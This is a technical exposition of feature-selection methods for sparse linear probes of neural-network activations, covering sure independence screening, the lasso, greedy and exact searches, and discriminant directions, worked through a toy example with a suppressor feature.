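Whitening also requires estimating $\Sigma$ from data. With $d$ features, $\Sigma$ has $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries. Yu and Olson had 12,288 latents, which gives 75.5 million entries, but only 550 examples (275 matched pairs of hazardous and harmless proteins). The sample estimate would have rank at most 548, so it would have no inverse, and there would be many directions along which the examples within each class don't vary at all. A method that used this estimate without correction would treat those directions as free of noise. They may separate the training examples perfectly but be useless on new ones.

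When there are many features, some pairs will correlate strongly in a sample by chance. Fan and Lv simulate 60 examples of 1,000 independent features and find that the largest sample correlation between any two features almost always exceeds 0.5, although every true correlation is zero. Chance correlations like these will make some features look like suppressors for others.

Ignoring correlations between features can work better than estimating them when there are many more features than examples. The *independence rule*, also called naive Bayes, gives each feature the weight $m_j/s_j^2$, as if all within-class correlations were zero. Fisher's linear discriminant instead uses the estimated $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. For two Gaussian classes, Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, prove that the independence rule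 greatly outperforms Fisher's under broad conditions when the number of features grows faster than the number of examples. *A Direct Approach to Sparse Discriminant Analysis in Ultra-high Dimensions* notes that a better estimate of $\Sigma^{-1}$ does not necessarily lead to better classification.

Fan and Fan show that the independence rule fails too if it uses every feature, because small errors in thousands of estimated means accumulate. Suppose that the features are independent with variance 1, that the two classes have $n/2$ examples each, and that the rule uses $m$ features. Let $S$ be the sum of their squared mean differences. Their formula for the accuracy then simplifies to approximately

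$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{S}{2\sqrt{S+4m/n}}\right)$$

With unlimited data, the term $4m/n$ vanishes and the formula becomes $\Phi(D/2)$, as before. Suppose ten features each have a mean difference of 1 and there are 60 examples. A rule that uses only those ten features has an accuracy of 94 per cent. Adding 4,490 uninformative features leaves $S$ at 10 but raises $4m/n$ from 0.67 to 300, which reduces the accuracy to 61 per cent.

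Fan and Fan's simulation is less idealized than this, with mildly correlated noise and 4,500 features, of which about 90 are informative, many only weakly. With 30 training examples per class, the independence rule misclassified 25.2 per cent of test examples when it used all the features. When Fan and Fan ranked the features by t-statistic and kept the best number of them, the error fell to 1.3 per cent. Ranking by the true mean differences, which are unknown in practice, reduced it to 0.2 per cent. Their rule for deciding how many features to keep chose about 30 on average, far fewer than the 90 or so informative ones, and gave an error of 1.5 per cent. Including a weakly informative feature can increase the test error, because the error in estimating its mean can outweigh the information it adds.

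These results are a good reason to rank features singly when examples are scarce, but they don't show that correlations are unimportant. On $x_1$ and $x_2$, the independence rule would give the suppressor a weight of zero and lose everything it adds. The shortage of data also affects the search for features much more than the final fit. The covariance matrix of five chosen features has only 15 distinct entries, and a few hundred examples are plenty to estimate it.

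Bickel and Levina describe a family of rules that ranges from ignoring correlations between features to using them fully. Fan and Lv find the same range in ridge regression, which fits all the weights together with a penalty $\lambda$ on their squares. With a tiny penalty, ridge regression is close to ordinary least squares. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights shrink towards zero, and on standardised features their proportions approach those of each feature's correlation with the target. Ranking features one at a time by correlation is therefore equivalent to ranking them by the weights of a dense linear fit with a very large penalty.

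### Sure independence screening

Fan and Lv studied when ranking features individually keeps all the relevant ones. Their method, *sure independence screening* (SIS), ranks features by their correlation with the outcome and keeps the top $d'$, where $d'$ is less than the number of examples $n$, such as $n-1$ or $n/\log n$. A slower method then selects from those features. With 1,000 examples, $n/\log n$ is about 145, so SIS would cut a dictionary of 131,072 latents to 145. The guarantee that SIS keeps the relevant features doesn't extend to keeping only the top five.

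The theory assumes that the outcome is a weighted sum of a few relevant features plus noise, $Y=\sum_j\beta_jX_j+\varepsilon$. It is a theory of regression, but it bears on probes, since least squares on labels coded as $+1$ and $-1$ gives a direction proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, the best direction in the Gaussian model. For standardised features, Fan and Lv prove that the probability of keeping every relevant feature tends to 1 as $n$ grows, on four main conditions:

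- The logarithm of the number of features grows more slowly than $n^{1-2\kappa}$, so the number itself may grow exponentially.
- Every relevant weight $|\beta_j|$ is at least of order $n^{-\kappa}$.
- For every relevant feature, $|\mathrm{cov}(Y,X_j)|/|\beta_j|$ stays above a fixed positive constant.
- The largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix grows no faster than $n^\tau$, with $2\kappa+\tau<1$, which excludes strong correlation across many features at once.

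A suppressor violates the condition on the covariance. It has a large weight in the best linear combination but no covariance with the outcome, so the ratio is zero. Fan and Lv state that the condition rules this case out. Fan and Fan prove a similar guarantee for the t-statistic in classification, and theirs doesn't require Gaussian noise. They define the important features as those whose means differ between the classes, so a suppressor is unimportant by definition and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the t-statistic will find it.

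To test the failure, Fan and Lv simulated

$$Y=5X_1+5X_2+5X_3-15\sqrt{\rho}\,X_4+\varepsilon$$

with $\rho=0.5$. Any two features other than $X_4$ have a correlation of $\rho$, and $X_4$ has a correlation of $\sqrt\rho$ with each of them. The contributions cancel, so $X_4$ is uncorrelated with $Y$ despite having the largest weight. With 100 features and 70 examples, SIS kept all four relevant features in 74 per cent of runs. With 1,000 features it never did. The *lasso*, which fits all the weights together under a penalty that sets many of them to zero, never did either, so fitting features jointly was no protection here.

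*Iterative sure independence screening* (ISIS) succeeded in every run. It works as follows:

1. Screen all the features by correlation with $Y$ and use a joint method, such as the lasso, to choose a few of the survivors.
2. Regress $Y$ on the chosen features and keep the residuals, the part of $Y$ that they fail to explain.
3. Screen the remaining features by correlation with the residuals, choose a few more, and repeat until the set is nearly as large as the number of examples.

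A suppressor can correlate with the residuals once its partner is in the set. In the earlier example, $x_2$ has no correlation with the label $Y$, but its correlation with the residuals from a regression on $x_1$ is $-0.31$. Using residuals also lowers the ranking of features that correlated with $Y$ only through features already chosen. *Ultrahigh dimensional variable selection* (2008) extends SIS and ISIS beyond the linear model.

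ISIS can still miss a pair when neither feature correlates noticeably with the label. If the partner feature is $0.01y+d$, for example, neither is likely to survive the first round among thousands of features, and regressing on the others doesn't make them stand out. The perfect record also comes from simulations with strong signals and little noise. Fan and Lv leave open how far the iteration relaxes the conditions of their theorem.

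### Single-feature ranking against the lasso

SIS only has to keep the relevant features, even if it keeps many others with them. In *A Comparison of the Lasso and Marginal Regression*, Genovese, Jin and colleagues (2012) ask when a single-feature ranking recovers exactly the relevant set, and whether the lasso does so more often. They use *marginal regression* to mean regressing the outcome on each feature separately and keeping the features with large coefficients.

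Without noise, the answer for marginal regression is simple. Let $C$ be the correlation matrix of the features, $R$ the set of relevant features, $N$ the rest, and $\beta_R$ the relevant weights. The marginal scores of the relevant features are the entries of $C_{RR}\beta_R$, and those of the others are the entries of $C_{NR}\beta_R$. Some threshold separates the two groups if and only if

$$\max|C_{NR}\,\beta_R| < \min|C_{RR}\,\beta_R|$$

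If any two relevant features are correlated, this fails for some weights, because a relevant feature's own contribution can exactly cancel what it picks up from the others, as in the suppressor case. The lasso avoids this particular problem because its main condition, $\max|C_{NR}C_{RR}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sgn}(\beta_R)|\le 1$, depends on the weights only through their signs.

Marginal regression can fail even when the relevant features are uncorrelated with each other. If two relevant features have weights 3 and 1, and an irrelevant feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each, the marginal scores are 3, 1 and $0.4\times(3+1)=1.6$, so the irrelevant feature outranks the weaker relevant one. The lasso's condition holds here, since $0.4+0.4$ is below 1.

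When one relevant feature is nearly a linear combination of the others, the lasso can fail where marginal regression succeeds, because the lasso's condition contains the inverse of $C_{RR}$. Genovese and colleagues give an example with three equally weighted relevant features, where the first has a correlation of $-0.5$ with the second and $c$ with the third. An irrelevant feature has correlation $r$ with the first and is uncorrelated with the other two. When $c=0.5$, both methods succeed as long as $r$ is below 0.5. When $c=0.85$, the three relevant features are close to collinear, and the lasso fails once $r$ exceeds 0.04, while marginal regression succeeds at every value $r$ can take.

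A cruder condition is easier to apply. If no two features have a correlation above $\mu$ in size, the $k$ relevant features certainly take the top $k$ places when

$$(2k-1)\,\mu\,\frac{\max|\beta_R|}{\min|\beta_R|}<1$$

An irrelevant feature can score at most $k\mu\max|\beta_R|$, and a relevant one must score at least $\min|\beta_R|-(k-1)\mu\max|\beta_R|$. Marginal regression is therefore guaranteed to rank every relevant feature above every irrelevant one when $(2k-1)\mu < \min|\beta_R|/\max|\beta_R|$. *Revisiting Marginal Regression* (Genovese, Jin and Wasserman, 2009) quotes a condition for the lasso from earlier work that is the same except that 1 replaces the ratio of weights. With correlations up to 0.05 and equal weights, both methods are guaranteed to work for up to ten relevant features. If the largest weight is three times the smallest, marginal regression is guaranteed to work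 only for up to three. *On the support recovery of marginal regression* (2019) centers its analysis on this spread of the weights and argues that earlier work rejected uniform guarantees for marginal regression because it neglected the spread or failed to separate its effect from that of the covariances.

These bounds are pessimistic because they cover the worst case. In the 2012 paper, when the weights are drawn at random, marginal regression recovers the relevant set with high probability under much weaker conditions. In simulations, it performs about as well as the lasso over a range of settings. The standard algorithm for tracing the lasso's solutions takes on the order of $d^3+nd^2$ operations, compared with $nd$ for marginal regression. Genovese and colleagues therefore conclude that for very large problems, marginal regression is the better choice even if it only performs as well as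 the lasso.

Most probes also don't require exact recovery of the relevant neurons. A ranking that selects a closely correlated neuron in place of a relevant one fails at exact recovery, but the probe may predict almost as well.

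## How do joint selection methods work, and what do they cost?

Finding the best $k$ features out of $d$ is NP-hard, so every joint method gives something up. Greedy methods build the set one feature at a time and never look at most of the possible sets. Penalised probes replace the limit on the number of features with a penalty on the size of the weights, which is a much easier problem but can have a different answer. Exact methods do find the best set, but they may take exponentially long to do it. (NP-hardness is a statement about the worst case. A particular layer may be far easier than that.)

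The four invented features are a good test because the best pair is known. The polysemantic neuron $x_1$ and its suppressor $x_2$ together reach 98 per cent accuracy, while $x_3$ and $x_4$, the two best individual features, together reach 76 per cent.

### Forward selection

The simplest joint method is greedy forward selection:

1. Train a probe on each feature alone and keep the best feature.
2. Train a probe on the kept features plus each remaining feature in turn, and add the feature that helps most.
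3. Repeat the second step until the set has $k$ features.

The first round of forward selection is the same as single-feature scoring. From the second round on, it scores each candidate by how much it improves a probe that already includes the selected features, so it does not select an exact copy of one of them, which would add nothing.

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, considered this method for BERT, a transformer language model whose final layer gives each word 768 numbers (hidden-state coordinates, which they call "neurons"). Choosing 50 of them takes 768 probes in the first round, 767 in the second and so on down to 719, or 37,175 in total. That is a lot if each probe is a neural network that needs many passes over the data, but quite manageable for logistic regression. Choosing three latents from a dictionary of 131,072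 takes 393,213 probes. At a thousand probes per second, that takes under seven minutes, while trying every triple would take 12,000 years.

On the four features, forward selection starts with $x_3$ and then adds $x_4$, which gives 76 per cent, compared with 73 for adding $x_1$ and 69 for adding $x_2$. It trains seven probes and misses the best pair, which could be found by training just six probes, one for each possible pair.

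Swapping one feature at a time does not fix this, because no single swap improves accuracy. Replacing either member of the selected pair with $x_1$ lowers accuracy to 73 per cent, and replacing it with $x_2$ lowers it to 69 per cent. To improve on the pair, the method would have to add both the suppressor and its partner at once.

*Orthogonal matching pursuit* is a version of the same search that requires less computation. It fits one probe per round, rather than one per candidate, and adds the feature that correlates most strongly with that probe's errors. Selecting 50 features takes 50 fits instead of 37,175. The method resembles iterative sure independence screening with one feature added at a time. On the four features, it makes the same two choices as forward selection.

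### How far forward selection can fall short

Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, proved a lower limit on how well forward selection does. Their result is about linear regression and about $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains. It carries over to the Gaussian model of a probe fairly directly. If the labels are $+1$ and $-1$ and the classes are equally common, then

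$$R^2=\frac{D^2}{D^2+4}$$

so the set with the highest $R^2$ is also the set with the highest accuracy. The best pair has an $R^2$ of 0.80, and the pair that forward selection finds has 0.33.

The guarantee depends on the *submodularity ratio* $\gamma$, which compares what features contribute one at a time with what they contribute all at once. Let $U$ be the set that forward selection returns. Then

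$$\gamma=\min_{L\subseteq U,\ |S|\le k}\ \frac{\sum_{j\in S}\big[R^2(L\cup\{j\})-R^2(L)\big]}{R^2(L\cup S)-R^2(L)}$$

where $S$ may be any set of at most $k$ features outside $L$. The theorem is

$$R^2(\text{forward})\ \ge\ (1-e^{-\gamma})\,R^2(\text{best})$$

When $\gamma$ is at least 1, forward selection reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible $R^2$. Das and Kempe had shown in earlier work that if there are no "conditional suppressors", the problem is submodular, meaning that $\gamma$ is at least 1. Suppressors push $\gamma$ towards zero, because their separate contributions are small and their joint contribution is large. In the example, the worst case is $L=\{x_3,x_4\}$ and $S=\{x_1,x_2\}$. Adding $x_1$ alone to $L$ raises $R^2$ by 0.046 and adding $x_2$ alone doesn't raise it, but adding both raises it by 0.488. So $\gamma$ is 0.094, and the theorem guarantees only 9 per cent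 of the best $R^2$. That corresponds to an accuracy of 61 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for the best pair. The bound is loose, since the pair that forward selection actually finds has 41 per cent of the best $R^2$, but that is still far below the best pair.

Das and Kempe also give a guarantee for single-feature scoring, which they call the "oblivious" algorithm. The guaranteed fraction of the best $R^2$ is $\gamma$, computed with $L$ empty, divided by the largest eigenvalue of any $k\times k$ block of the features' correlation matrix. For the four features, this is about 6 per cent. Dividing by the eigenvalue lowers the guarantee when features are redundant, because single-feature scoring ignores redundancy.

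Correlation between features does not by itself hurt forward selection. Two exact copies of $x_3$ make the correlation matrix singular, so older guarantees, which depend on its smallest eigenvalue, give no useful bound. But each copy contributes as much alone as the two do together, so their separate contributions add up to twice their joint contribution, a ratio of 2. In Das and Kempe's experiments on two real data sets and a synthetic one, the correlation matrices were nearly singular while $\gamma$ stayed well above the smallest eigenvalue, and they think this partly explains why greedy methods so often work. However, $\gamma$ is a minimum over a vast number of sets, so it is impractical to compute it for a layer of thousands of neurons and check whether the guarantee is useful there.

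Most probes use logistic loss, which the 2011 theorem doesn't cover. Das and Kempe (2018), in *Approximate Submodularity and its Applications*, state the same guarantee for greedy maximisation of any set function with ratio $\gamma$. *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (2016) shows that likelihood functions in general, including that of logistic regression, have a ratio above zero if the loss curves upwards enough in every direction that involves only a few features. A suppressor and its partner make this condition harder to meet too. Moving their weights in opposite directions barely changes the probe's output, because their shared noise cancels, so the loss is nearly flat along that direction.

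### Scoring sets without retraining

Forward selection takes a lot of computation because a feature's best weight depends on which other features the probe uses. In the Gaussian model, the best logistic weights for $x_1,\dots,x_4$ together are 8.22, $-8$, 1 and 1, but the best weight for $x_1$ alone is 0.22.

The means and covariances of the features have no such problem. If a vector is Gaussian, any part of it is Gaussian too, with the matching part of the mean and the matching block of the covariance matrix. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues built their probe on this property:

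1. Fit one Gaussian to the activations of each class, using all 768 coordinates.
2. To score a set, read off the entries of each mean and each covariance matrix that belong to the set.
3. Use Bayes' rule with these smaller Gaussians to compute the probability of each label on validation examples.
4. Add the coordinate that gives the highest log-likelihood, and repeat.

They call such a probe *decomposable* because one round of training gives a probe for every subset. The search is still greedy, so it would still choose $x_3$ and $x_4$. The Gaussians contain enough information to show that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are better, but forward selection never scores that pair. Someone who suspects suppressors could score all 294,528 pairs among 768 coordinates, since each pair needs only a $2\times2$ block. With so many pairs, though, the best score will be partly due to chance, so the winning pair would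 need checking on fresh examples.

This method gives each class its own covariance matrix, so the boundary between two classes is a conic section, such as an ellipse or a parabola, and the result isn't strictly a linear probe. If the classes shared one covariance matrix, the same method would give a linear probe with weights $\Sigma_S^{-1}\delta_S$, where $S$ marks the entries in the chosen set.

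The sample covariance is singular when there are more coordinates than examples, so Torroba Hennigen and colleagues add a prior. They have no similar fix for activations that aren't Gaussian. Adding a coordinate can never reduce the information that a set carries, but their estimates began to fall after a certain number of coordinates because the Gaussians fit some of the added ones poorly. SAE latents would presumably be a worse case, since they are zero on most inputs. The single fit also becomes demanding for a large dictionary, since with 131,072 latents each class's covariance matrix has 8.6 billion distinct entries.

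*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) drops the Gaussian assumption and trains one linear classifier, with the same weights for every subset. Each training step draws five random subsets, sets all the coordinates outside each subset to zero, and adjusts the weights to predict the labels from the remaining coordinates. Training also adjusts the distribution that the subsets are drawn from, making subsets that predict well more likely, with a small bonus for keeping the distribution spread out. The simpler version of the method includes each coordinate independently, with its own probability. The other version first draws a size and then a subset of that size, which takes more computation. After training, a greedy search scores candidate sets with the weights held fixed.

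Without the random subsets, the weights would suit only a probe that uses all the coordinates. Even with them, the weights are a compromise. The weight of $x_1$ should be 8.22 when $x_2$ is present and 0.22 when it is absent, and the weight of $x_2$ should be $-8$ when $x_1$ is present and zero otherwise. No single pair of weights can meet all these conditions, so sharing weights probably does the most harm where suppressors matter.

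Stańczak and colleagues compared their shared probe with one retrained for every subset. They drew random subsets of BERT coordinates for six grammatical properties, each in a different language, and computed the share of the uncertainty about the property that each probe removed. With 10 coordinates, the version of the shared probe that draws a subset size first removed 4 per cent and the retrained probe removed 10. With 50 coordinates the figures were 21 and 36 per cent, and with 500 they were 77 and 79. Relative to what the retrained probe removes, the loss is therefore greatest for the smallest sets, which are the ones that matter for sparse probing. However, the shared probe is much faster. For one English property it took minutes or even seconds on a single graphics card, while retraining took hours. An analyst can also search with the shared weights and then retrain once on the selected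 set.

### L1 and elastic-net probes

A penalised probe chooses features in the course of fitting all the weights at once. The lasso, or L1 probe, minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_i \ell(y_i,\ w\cdot x_i+b)+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$$

This is a convex problem, so standard software finds its minimum even with many thousands of features. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, and more of them as $\lambda$ grows. All the weights are zero if $\lambda$ is large enough. The *lasso path* is the series of solutions as $\lambda$ decreases from that value.

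The first feature on the path is easy to work out. Suppose all the weights are zero and the intercept matches the share $p$ of positive examples. Moving the weight $w_j$ slightly away from zero, in the better of the two directions, reduces the average logistic loss at the rate $p(1-p)|m_j|$, where $m_j$ is the mean difference. It raises the penalty at the rate $\lambda$. So every weight stays at zero as long as

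$$\lambda\ \ge\ p(1-p)\max_j|m_j|$$

and the first feature to enter is the one with the largest mean difference. If the features all have the same overall variance, as they do after the usual scaling, it is the feature with the largest correlation with the label. An L1 probe with a penalty so strong that one feature survives is therefore single-feature scoring under another name.

After that, the two methods differ. Joint selection only adds features that correlate with the current probe's errors, which redundant features don't. For example, the feature $x_5$ from earlier is $x_3$ plus independent noise. Its correlation with the errors is always about a quarter smaller than that of $x_3$, so it never enters the path, although on its own it predicts slightly better than $x_1$.

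A suppressor does enter the L1 path, but late. For the four features, scaled to unit variance and fitted by least squares with loss measured as half the mean squared error, $x_3$ and $x_4$ enter together at $\lambda=0.447$, $x_1$ enters at 0.276, and $x_2$ at 0.117. The only two-feature model on the path is $x_3$ and $x_4$. Below $\lambda=0.104$, however, the two largest weights belong to $x_1$ and $x_2$, so ranking features by the size of their weights selects that pair instead. An L1 probe can therefore return either pair, depending on the strength of the penalty. The suppressor enters late because cancelling noise takes large weights of opposite sign (8.22 and $-8$, against 1 and 1 for the other pair), which add heavily to any penalty on the size of the weights.

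Whether the lasso finds the right features, even with unlimited data, depends on the *irrepresentable condition*, the sign-based condition from the comparison with marginal regression. To check it, one predicts each irrelevant feature from the relevant ones by linear regression, flips the sign of each coefficient whose feature has a negative weight in the true model, and adds the coefficients up. The sum must not exceed 1 in absolute value for any irrelevant feature. Suppose two uncorrelated neurons each detect one kind of French text, and a third, irrelevant neuron has a correlation of 0.6 with each. The sum is 1.2, so the condition fails. If the two relevant weights are equal, the irrelevant neuron enters the lasso path first, as it would in forward selection, because it is correlated with both relevant neurons.

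With little data, the lasso can fail even when the condition is met. In Fan and Lv's simulation with a hidden fourth variable, it failed in every run with 1,000 features. That simulation meets the condition because a regression of each irrelevant feature on the four variables gives the hidden one a coefficient of 0.71 and each of the others a coefficient of zero.

As Das and Kempe point out, penalised methods also give no direct control over $k$. To get five features, one has to try different values of $\lambda$ until exactly five weights are nonzero. Gurnee and colleagues avoid this by fitting one L1 probe, keeping the $k$ neurons with the largest absolute weights, and training a new probe on those. But this ranking depends on each neuron's scale, since doubling the scale halves the weight the neuron needs. The ranking can also be arbitrary when two neurons are exact copies, because the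 L1 penalty is the same however the weight is divided between them.

A penalty on the squared weights, called L2 or ridge, divides the weight equally among duplicate neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) describes the choice as one between a few specialised neurons, which L1 tends to pick, and groups of correlated neurons, which L2 keeps together. The *elastic net* combines both penalties and lets the analyst set the balance. Dividing the weight can distort a ranking by weight. If ten copies share a total weight of 2, each gets 0.2 and ranks below a lone neuron with a weight of 0.3. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspect for such reasons that choosing sets by how well they predict is more robust than choosing them by the size of a probe's weights.

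### Working backwards

Backward elimination starts from the full set and repeatedly removes the feature whose loss does least harm. It therefore first evaluates a suppressor while its partner is still in the set. On the four features, removing $x_3$ or $x_4$ barely lowers accuracy, which stays above 98 per cent, but removing $x_1$ or $x_2$ would lower it sharply. Elimination drops $x_3$ and $x_4$ in turn and ends with the best pair.

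If elimination continues down to a single feature, it fails to find the best one. It has already removed the better single features, so when only $x_1$ and $x_2$ remain, the best it can do is keep $x_1$, which scores 63 per cent.

| Size of set | Best set | Forward selection | Backward elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_3$ or $x_4$ (69%) | $x_3$ or $x_4$ (69%) | $x_1$ (63%) |
| 2 | $x_1$, $x_2$ (98%) | $x_3$, $x_4$ (76%) | $x_1$, $x_2$ (98%) |
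| 3 | $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ or $x_4$ (98%) | $x_1$, $x_3$, $x_4$ (78%) | $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ or $x_4$ (98%) |

The best single feature here isn't in the best pair, so no procedure that only adds features, or only removes them, can find the best set at every size.

Backward elimination also takes a lot of compute. Going from 768 features to 50 by testing every possible removal requires training 294,021 probes, about eight times as many as forward selection, and most of them have hundreds of inputs. It needs plenty of data as well. With more features than examples, the starting probe can usually separate the training examples perfectly, and it still can after almost any single feature is removed. The training labels then provide little basis for choosing which feature to remove.

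Gurnee and colleagues propose *adaptive thresholding*, a form of backward elimination that needs less compute because it trains one probe per step instead of one per possible removal. They train an elastic-net logistic probe on a large set of neurons, keep those with the largest absolute weights, retrain on those, and repeat on a schedule of shrinking sizes. Halving the set each time reduces 1,024 neurons to 8 with eight probes, including one at each intermediate size. They recommend the method for comparing many values of $k$.

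The method's choices depend on the penalty, as any penalised probe's do. With a weak penalty, the first fit on the four features gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ by far the largest weights, so the method keeps them, but with a strong penalty it keeps $x_3$ and $x_4$. Removing many neurons at once also risks losing a useful signal entirely. If ten neurons carry copies of the signal and share its weight, a single cut can remove all ten. Removing them one at a time would shift each lost copy's weight to the others, so the last copy would survive with all of it. Smaller steps reduce this risk but require more fits.

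### Exact search with cutting planes

*Sparse Classification* (Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys, 2017) treats feature selection as a yes-or-no decision about each feature and solves the problem exactly. In the paper's tests, the method found optimal probes within minutes on data with tens of thousands of examples and tens of thousands of features. It doesn't have to try every set of features, because each probe it fits also rules out many other sets.

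Let $c(S)$ be the lowest loss that a probe can reach on the training data with the set $S$, including a ridge penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$. Fit that probe, and let $a_i$ be the slope of the loss at example $i$, which for logistic regression is the predicted probability minus the label. Duality then gives a lower limit on the loss of any other set $S'$:

$$c(S')\ \ge\ c(S)\ +\sum_{j\ \text{removed}}\frac{\lambda w_j^2}{2}\ -\sum_{j\ \text{added}}\frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big(\sum_i a_i x_{ij}\Big)^2$$

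Removing a feature costs at least an amount that depends on its weight, and adding one helps by at most an amount that depends on how closely it tracks the probe's errors. Each such inequality is a *cutting plane*. The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Fit a probe on some starting set and record its inequality.
2. Find the set of $k$ features with the smallest lower limit, given all the inequalities so far. This step is an integer program and trains no probes.
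3. Fit a probe on that set and record the new inequality.
4. Stop when the smallest lower limit is as high as the best loss found so far. No set can then do better.

If time runs out first, the difference between the two numbers still shows how much better an undiscovered set could be. *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* (2022) also uses cutting planes, along with quadratic cuts, to tell when a feature isn't worth exploring further. It gains more speed by using the exponential loss, whose minimum has a formula.

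On synthetic data, Bertsimas and colleagues found that exact search was slow when there were too few examples, and the optimal set of features was not the true one. Above a threshold number of examples, the algorithm ran faster and recovered exactly the true features. They prove, under assumptions about the data, that this threshold is at most a constant times $(2+\sigma^2)\,k\log(d-k)$, where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise. Increasing $d$ from 10,000 features to 131,072 raises this bound by only 28 per cent when $k$ is 5, whereas doubling $k$ roughly doubles it.

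Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to neurons and called it *optimal sparse probing*. They trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that uses the hinge loss in place of the logistic loss, and then fitted a logistic regression to the neurons it chose. The certificate of optimality guarantees only that no other set of $k$ neurons, among those the search was given, has a lower hinge loss on the training examples with that ridge penalty. It doesn't cover logistic loss or performance on new examples. A search produces the certificate only if it finishes, and searches often ran into the one-minute limit, especially for larger $k$.

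In the inequality above, the ridge penalty $\lambda$ appears in the denominator of the last term. A weak penalty therefore makes the possible improvement from each new feature look enormous, so the limits are too low to rule anything out and the search takes a long time. Gurnee and colleagues say they often had to set the penalty fairly high to speed up convergence. But a strong penalty disadvantages cancelling pairs. On the four features, scaled to unit variance and with squared loss, $x_3$ and $x_4$ become the optimal pair once $\lambda$ is large enough to shrink the weight of a lone feature by about a tenth. An exact method would then return the same pair as single-feature scoring and prove it optimal.

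### Screening first

In practice, joint methods rarely search the whole layer. Gurnee and colleagues first kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference, and only the top 50 for optimal sparse probing. In their largest model, which has 16,384 neurons per layer, that is about 6 and 0.3 per cent of the layer. Fifty neurons can still form 537 million different sets of eight. Even with these cuts, the runtimes they list range from 0.3 seconds for the mean difference to 7.8 for an L1 probe, 32 for mutual information and 53 for optimal sparse probing.

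No later step can recover what the screen discards. In the example, $x_2$ has a mean difference of exactly zero, so any screen that drops even one of the four features drops $x_2$. An exact search over the remaining features will then return $x_3$ and $x_4$, the best pair left. Its certificate covers only the neurons that passed the screen. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using fast scores to find the relevant neurons and optimal methods to improve and verify the result, which is sound advice as long as one remembers this limit.

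Type B neurons, which fire on only some of the French texts and never on others, are less likely to be screened out. Each has a mean difference of its own, so it can survive if the screen keeps enough features, which is a good reason to keep a thousand rather than fifty. A pure suppressor survives even a generous screen only by luck. Finding one requires screening for something else, such as correlation with the errors of a first probe, as in iterative screening, or within-class correlation with the surviving features. The second check takes little compute. Comparing 1,024 survivors with 16,384 neurons gives about 17 million correlations, which can be computed with one matrix multiplication, and $x_2$ would be easy to spot because its correlation with $x_1$ is 0.99. This check would also let in redundant neurons that correlate with a survivor because they carry the same signal, but a joint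 method can then remove them.

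## How does a dense probe choose its direction?

A probe that keeps every neuron still needs a weight for each one. As with selecting neurons, the weights can be set separately, using each neuron's own difference between the classes, or jointly. On the polysemantic neuron $x_1$ and its suppressor $x_2$, setting the weights separately gives 63 per cent accuracy and setting them jointly gives 98 per cent, although both probes use the same two neurons.

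### Weights set one at a time or together

The simplest dense probe uses the mean differences as weights, $w=\delta$. This *difference-in-means* direction points from the centre of the negative examples to the centre of the positive ones. Each weight depends only on its own neuron. For $x_1$ and $x_2$ the weights are 2 and 0, so the probe ignores the suppressor and does exactly as well as $x_1$ alone.

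With all four invented features, the weights are 2, 0, 1 and 1. The largest weight goes to $x_1$, whose noise is three times as strong as that of $x_3$ or $x_4$. The probe's accuracy is only 69 per cent, no better than with $x_3$ alone. Dividing each mean difference by the feature's variance, as the independence rule does, raises the accuracy to 78 per cent.

Fisher's linear discriminant, also called *linear discriminant analysis* (LDA), uses $w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ instead. For the pair, the weights are 8.22 and $-8$. To see what the inverse covariance does, write the two activations as

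$$\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\end{pmatrix} = y\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}+d\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}+e\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

French moves the activations along $(1,0)$, the direction of the mean difference, and legal prose moves them along $(1,1)$. The LDA direction is almost perpendicular to $(1,1)$ and about 44 degrees away from the mean difference. If we project onto a unit vector in the LDA direction instead of the mean difference direction, the gap between the classes falls from 2 to 1.43, but the standard deviation of the noise falls from 3 to 0.35, so the classes are much better separated.

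Logistic regression also sets its weights jointly. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove that logistic regression finds the same direction as LDA for two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance and unlimited data. They first whiten the activations, which makes the line between the class means the best direction. Undoing the whitening turns this line into $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$.

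With limited data, logistic regression and LDA can choose different directions. If a flat boundary separates the training examples perfectly, logistic regression approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes as its penalty shrinks to zero. Only the examples nearest the boundary determine that direction, whereas LDA uses means and covariances computed from all the examples.

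Difference in means and LDA agree when the noise has the same variance in every direction, because $\Sigma$ is then a multiple of the identity matrix. In some real cases they are close. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the logistic direction with the difference in means by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0.72 for the two directions in the example. For the concept of compassion, the average cosine was 0.99 on a Llama model and 0.98 on a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 on Llama and 0.80 on Qwen. The paper attributes the lowest value to greater overlap between honest and dishonest examples. In the Gaussian model, the shape of the noise must matter too, because the two directions coincide at any level of overlap when the noise has the same variance in every direction.

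Rotating the activation space rotates both directions with it and leaves the predictions unchanged. A dense probe of either kind therefore makes sense on the residual stream, even though its individual weights there mean little.

### How regularisation changes the weights

LDA needs the inverse of $\Sigma$, which doesn't exist when there are fewer examples than neurons. The usual remedy is to add a constant $\lambda$ to every variance:

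$$w_\lambda = (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\delta$$

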